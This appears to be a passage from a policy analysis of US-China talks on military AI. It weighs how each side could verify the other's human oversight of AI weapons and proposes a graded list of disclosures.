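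The two militaries have also held their own talks. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). Officers then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how the two sides had carried out their rules for safe encounters at sea and in the air over the past year (Global Times, *China, US militaries hold working group meeting*, 2026).

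The Shanghai meeting is the closest precedent for a certificate in any of these talks, because each military had to discuss its own conduct with a rival that had witnessed many of the same events. The public learned only that the review took place. Officers could extend the review to encounters with uncrewed ships and aircraft without creating a new institution, but they could not use it to examine software that never leaves a headquarters.

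For now, no one is clearly responsible for discussing how either army oversees its AI. Trade and finance officials appear to lead the AI dialogue, and the military talks cover crises and encounters. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should be involved in major military action. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That plan could include a written version of the understanding on AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* notes that the two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

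### Chinese doubts about an American certificate

China has good reasons to distrust an American certificate, including the rule change of June 2026 and the uncertainty over the weapons directive. A treaty might not reassure it either, since it complains in its 2025 white paper that "a certain country", clearly the United States, left the treaties on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles.

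The American rules also have gaps in areas that worry China. China accuses the United States of large-scale cyberattacks on other countries' critical infrastructure, but the weapons directive excludes cyber weapons. The rules allow senior review to be waived in urgent cases, and a crisis over Taiwan would be an obvious one.

If a detailed Chinese return named the PLA's suppliers, the United States could use it to restrict exports to them, as well as for intelligence. In November the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

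China has more ways to check an American certificate than the United States has to check a Chinese one. It can read congressional reports, court filings and the American press. In China, a reporter or legislator who exposed a false certificate might go to prison.

Americans could reasonably conclude that China should disclose more to make up for this difference. Chinese officials could object that even equal reporting would demand more of China, because the United States has already published much of the information. A fairer trade would require new disclosures from both sides. The United States might reveal how many autonomous weapons it has exempted from senior review, and China might publish the titles and main requirements of its testing rules.

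### What to ask for

The table starts with the disclosures closest to China's past practice.

| Disclosure | Chinese precedent | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Principles** | Papers since 2021 | Very little that is new |
| **Reciprocal nuclear statement** | A 1998 promise with the United States not to target each other; the 2024 statement on human control | Some willingness to cooperate, but nothing it could easily check |
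| **Organisation chart** | The PLA's announcements of its main departments and forces in 2016 and 2024 | Where to look, if the chart names the office that reviews AI |
| **Notice of certain events** | Advance notice to some countries of a 2024 missile test in the Pacific; a launch-notification agreement with Russia | Facts that it can often compare with its own sensors |
| **Yearly private review of incidents** | The maritime talks with the United States | How the PLA explains events that both sides saw |
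| **Summaries of PLA testing rules** | State-media summaries of new regulations | What PLA testers must do, though not whether they do it |
| **Numbers of reviews, refusals and waivers** | None found for military AI; spending returns are a distant parallel | Whether reviewers ever stop a weapon |
| **Review files or visits to a review office** | None found for military AI; chemical inspections are a distant parallel | How reviewers handled particular weapons |

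The first five would fit China's past practice, and the last two would clearly break with it. The summaries fall in between, because China has published such summaries for its own citizens but not as part of an international agreement.

The 1998 promise shows the limits of a reciprocal statement. Neither side could see where the other's missiles were aimed, and crews can usually retarget a missile within minutes. A new statement on AI would be just as hard to check, but it could at least define "human control" and cover both attack warning and the order to launch.

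China could provide an organisation chart naming the reviewing office without revealing anything about its weapons. The chart would be useful because other governments could then ask for that office by name in the military talks. Evasive answers, or an official who had never heard of the office, would cast doubt on whether it carries out the reviews.

Published numbers would be far more informative, partly because China so rarely releases them. Suppose an American analyst sees a 60% chance that the PLA's oversight is sound. Suppose also that China would publish its refusals and waivers 5% of the time if its oversight were sound and 1% of the time if it were not. Publication would raise the analyst's estimate to 88%, if the figures looked credible. Silence would lower it only to 59%, because China would probably stay silent in either case. The United States should therefore not treat Chinese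 secrecy as proof of poor oversight.

A negotiator could begin by seeking an agreed text of the Shenzhen understanding, the name of the reviewing office on each side, and a place for AI in the yearly maritime review, and then seek summaries of testing rules. China's 2023 initiative would help with the harder requests because it calls for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". The initiative asks this of AI developers in general, and the negotiator could ask whether China applies the same standard to the PLA.
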